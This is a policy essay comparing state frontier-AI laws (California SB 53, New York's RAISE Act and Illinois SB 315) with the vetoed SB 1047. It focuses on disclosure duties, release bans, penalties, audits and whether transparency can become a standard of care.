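On the day he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li and two other academics to advise the state on governing advanced AI. Nine months later, they recommended that developers disclose much more about their safety practices. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that mainly require disclosure. None of these laws imposes a general duty of reasonable care or bans the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk.

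### What Newsom's experts recommended

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) set out the group's conclusions that June. Li led the work with Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the former judge who wrote the California Supreme Court's gas leak decision. The draft's reviewers included Bengio and Lessig, who had supported SB 1047, and Stoica, who had opposed it. The group did not endorse or oppose any bill.

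The experts started from what they called an "evidence dilemma". If legislators act before they understand a risk, their rules may be useless, but if they wait for proof, they may act too late. The experts proposed laws that would produce evidence. Developers would publish their safety practices and test results, independent researchers would check them, and companies would report incidents after release.

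Developers were disclosing little of this voluntarily. In a 2024 index, the largest developers scored an average of 31% for openness about how they reduced risks and 15% for openness about their models' effects on society. Some companies' terms of service also let them ban outside researchers who looked for safety flaws. The experts wanted a safe harbor for these researchers, which is different from the ones developers have sought for themselves.

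Bommasani and colleagues used the tobacco industry as a warning. Cigarette companies' own research had confirmed that smoking was harmful, but they told the public that the science was uncertain. The first federal warning, in 1966, was a single line on the packet. Millions of people smoked for decades before lawsuits exposed what the companies knew. A 1998 settlement cost the companies an estimated $200 billion or more over 25 years.

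This history shaped what the experts said about liability. They treated lawsuits mostly as a slow and expensive substitute for legislation. They said that if developers published their safety practices and outsiders verified them, careful companies would face less risk from lawsuits and careless ones more. The experts briefly mentioned Colorado's duty of care but did not say whether California should have one.

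They also suggested encouraging insurance. In comments on the draft, Gabriel Weil and Mackenzie Arnold (2025), writing for themselves and not for the Institute for Law & AI, answered that insurance complements clear tort liability but cannot replace it. That seems right, because a developer that doubts it will ever have to pay for a disaster has little reason to insure against one.

The experts' examples of successful regulation do not fit their recommendations very well. They praised seat belt requirements, building codes and pesticide rules for making people safer without ruining an industry, and all three require safe conduct. American carmakers have had to install seat belts since 1968, and a law that only made them disclose whether they did would have saved fewer lives. The experts could answer that nobody had yet found the equivalent of a seat belt for frontier AI. They described current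 methods of testing models as "nascent and ad hoc".

The experts compared thresholds based on a developer's size, a model's cost, its abilities and its effect on the public. A model's abilities are a better guide to danger than its cost, but nobody can measure them until the model exists, which is too late for duties that apply before training. The experts advised against ordinary measures of company size because a small company such as DeepSeek can build a very influential model. California's legislators still used one such measure, revenue, in SB 53.

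### What the three laws require

Wiener rewrote SB 53 in July 2025 to carry out the experts' recommendations. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called the new version much narrower than SB 1047. Newsom signed it on September 29, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Center Forward (2026).

The law requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, report on new models, and disclose serious incidents. It also bars them from retaliating against whistleblowers. The New Republic puts the threshold for a catastrophe at serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage.

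New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act followed in December 2025, and Illinois's SB 315 followed in July 2026. The table draws largely on *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Models above 10^26 operations; heaviest duties only above $500 million in revenue | Much the same as SB 53 | Frontier developers and their auditors |
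| Care or release duties | Reasonable care; no release at unreasonable risk | None | None in the final text | No general duty of care |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, updated yearly |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in danger | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in danger |
| Outside audits | Yearly | Optional, but developers must disclose whether they used one | Same as SB 53 | Yearly |
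| Penalties and enforcement | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30%; attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation; attorney general | Up to $1 million, then $3 million; attorney general | Penalties for auditors as well as developers |

SB 53 turns a company's safety promises into legal obligations. In 2024, a developer could announce that it would test every model for its ability to help someone make biological weapons, skip the test and face no specific penalty. Under SB 53, the attorney general can sue the developer for breaking that promise.

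But the developer decides what its framework promises. If the framework allows the release of a model that can help a novice make a weapon, releasing that model does not break it. A developer can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Under SB 1047, a weak protocol would itself have been evidence that the developer had not taken reasonable care.

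The penalties are also small for companies of this size. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue earns enough to cover a $1 million penalty in less than a day. Under SB 1047, the maximum first penalty for a $1 billion training run would have been $100 million, though it would usually have applied only after harm or an imminent threat.

### How New York lost its ban on dangerous releases

New York came closest to enacting the central rule of SB 1047. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have prohibited large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A developer would have had to judge that risk before release, and the attorney general could have challenged the judgment in court.

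The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the ban made New York's bill better than California's law. The group wanted "recourse against companies that fail to protect the public", even when a company had published everything the law required.

The bill then went to Governor Kathy Hochul. A New York governor can sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will pass agreed changes, called chapter amendments, early the next year. *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026) reports that Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19 with amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. The amendments removed the release ban and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

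New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and the amended law gives the state's financial regulator an office to oversee frontier developers. The office may notice that a developer's framework is bad, but that does not make it unlawful for the developer to release its model.

### Why disclosure can leave a dangerous release lawful

Suppose a developer finds that its new model can break into a power grid's control systems, and that the model's safeguards fail about once in ten attempts. The developer publishes these results accurately, weighs the risk against the benefits of release, as its framework requires, and releases the model. This would probably be lawful under SB 53, but SB 1047 or the original RAISE Act would have let the attorney general argue that the risk was unreasonable.

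Disclosure might still stop the release. Customers could object, journalists could report the results, and the developer's lawyers would know that a victim could use the results in a negligence suit. These pressures work best on companies that care about their reputations and expect to be solvent after a disaster. They also depend on the public understanding a technical report quickly, since a model with downloadable weights can spread within hours.

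CSIS makes the same argument using Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to give only vetted organizations access to Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software flaws by itself. CSIS approves of the decision but points out that no authority could have compelled it, and that another company might have released such a model for commercial reasons. It concludes that only a binding law can guarantee this kind of restraint.

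That slightly understates the government's power. CSIS itself reports that in June a federal export control directive blocked people who were not US citizens from using Mythos. But export controls are a crude tool for this purpose, because they restrict foreigners' access to a model and would not stop an American criminal from using it to attack a power grid.

### Which objections came back?

Dropping the duty did not satisfy every opponent. In September 2025, when SB 53 no longer resembled SB 1047, *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025) set out Andreessen Horowitz's constitutional case against state AI laws and named proposals in California and New York. It argued that states should police harmful uses and leave the national AI market to Congress, an objection that applies to a disclosure law almost as much as to a duty of care.

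OpenAI made a narrower request in August 2025, urging Newsom to treat a developer as complying with state rules if it had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with the federal government. Legislators granted part of this request. According to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026), all three laws let developers satisfy some duties by meeting substantially equivalent federal standards. OpenAI later based its blueprint for a federal law on all three, as the Institute for Security and Technology explained.

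The worry about startups also returned. Jack Clark of Anthropic said in June 2025 that the RAISE Act's fines could endanger smaller companies, although the bill applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on training. Andrew Gounardes, the state senator who sponsored it, replied that he had designed it to exclude small companies. The revenue test in the final law weakens this objection further.

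Some critics still want more attention to the uses of AI. In December, Howell (2026) argued in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* that managing risks in the industries that use AI is as important as managing the risks of frontier models, and that developers can't do it alone. She is right, but a state can manage both kinds of risk.

Complaints about vague standards and liability for strangers' crimes mostly disappeared once the bills no longer contained a duty of care. Illinois has created a newer problem by making auditors liable to penalties. CSIS fears that this will discourage independent researchers, who are already scarce, from evaluating models.

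### California's auditing law and its missing safe harbor

California has taken a slower route to outside audits. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* lists SB 813 among the laws enacted in 2026. SB 813 directs the Government Operations Agency to convene working groups to develop standards for the private organizations that check AI developers. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors and bars unregistered auditors from offering AI audits.

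SB 813 started out as a much bigger change to liability. An early version in 2025 would have given a developer a defense against claims for injury or property damage if an approved private body had certified its model. This was close to Dean Ball's proposal to trade certification for protection from lawsuits.

The enacted law does not appear to include the safe harbor. The Transparency Coalition describes it as setting standards and procedures for auditors, with no protection for the developers they audit. So far, California has therefore declined to create either a new duty of care for frontier developers or a new protection from the duty they already have under negligence law.

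### Were the critics right about the cost?

One explanation for the missing duty is that legislators came to agree with the critics. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, offers the best version of this case. It calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can, and says transparency also holds developers to safety commitments.

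That is a good reason not to write a list of required tests into a statute, but a weaker reason to reject a duty of reasonable care, which already has the flexibility AEI wants.

The three states also learned nothing new about what the duty would cost. No state had tried it, and the California report contains no estimate. Illinois did decide that audits, which a16z and Anthropic had both complained about in 2024, were an acceptable burden. OpenAI wants to copy the Illinois law nationally, which suggests that at least one large developer agrees.

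### Or did legislators take what they could get?

Politics explains more of the omission than cost does. The legislatures of California and New York both passed bills that restricted dangerous releases, but Governor Newsom vetoed California's bill and Governor Hochul negotiated the restriction out of New York's. If legislators had concluded that the restriction was too costly, they would more likely have removed it themselves.

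Wiener also had to get his next bill, SB 53, past the governor who had vetoed SB 1047. Legislators added compulsory outside audits to the bill in July 2025 but removed them before the final vote, and it became law without them. In July, the Carnegie Endowment observed that legislators in different states still disagreed about what should follow SB 1047, with New York's bill barring some releases and Wiener's relying on transparency.

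By 2026 that disagreement had narrowed. CSIS describes a "lock-in effect", in which other states moved toward SB 53 once its passage had shown what could become law. CSIS found that the bills closest to existing industry practice passed, while the most demanding ones failed. It attributes the loss of release bans to industry opposition and to concern that the bans were too prescriptive, so the critics' arguments may have played a part as well as their lobbying.

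SB 53 was easier to pass because it resembled what companies already did, which gave them less reason to fight it. That resemblance also limits how much the law can change what they do. The requirement to publish and follow a safety framework affects developers that have none or ignore their own, but a developer that already follows a public framework has to do little more, even if that framework is too weak.

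### Can transparency become a standard of care?

Supporters of SB 53 offer a more hopeful explanation, that disclosure comes first because courts and legislators need to know what careful developers do. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) calls the law "a critical first step" that should produce evidence for later policy. Ball was one of the work's advisers, which shows how much less divisive SB 53 is than SB 1047.

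Compulsory frameworks give courts more evidence of industry practice to use in ordinary negligence cases. They could also help a careless developer defend itself. If every framework allows releases after ambiguous test results, a developer sued over such a release can argue that it did what its rivals do, and a court would need a good reason to find the whole industry careless.

Developers may also respond to the law by promising less. A company that breaks a specific commitment can be penalized, and victims can use the commitment as evidence, so lawyers will tend to prefer "we will consider appropriate testing" to "we will run these six tests". A duty of care would encourage specific commitments, because a vague framework would itself make the developer look careless. This is a good reason to think disclosure and a duty of care would work better together than disclosure does alone.

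California is already discussing measures that go beyond transparency. Newsom's November 2026 recommendations would have the state set baseline safety standards, which companies now set themselves. They would also require independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026). Another proposal would let the state limit the use of AI to design its own successors. Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026).

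These proposals go well beyond disclosure, but they would not simply restore SB 1047's duty. Standards set by the state would tell developers more clearly what they have to do, which many opponents said they wanted in 2024. But the standards would need frequent updates, and a developer that met them all might still release a model with a danger the state had not thought to test for.
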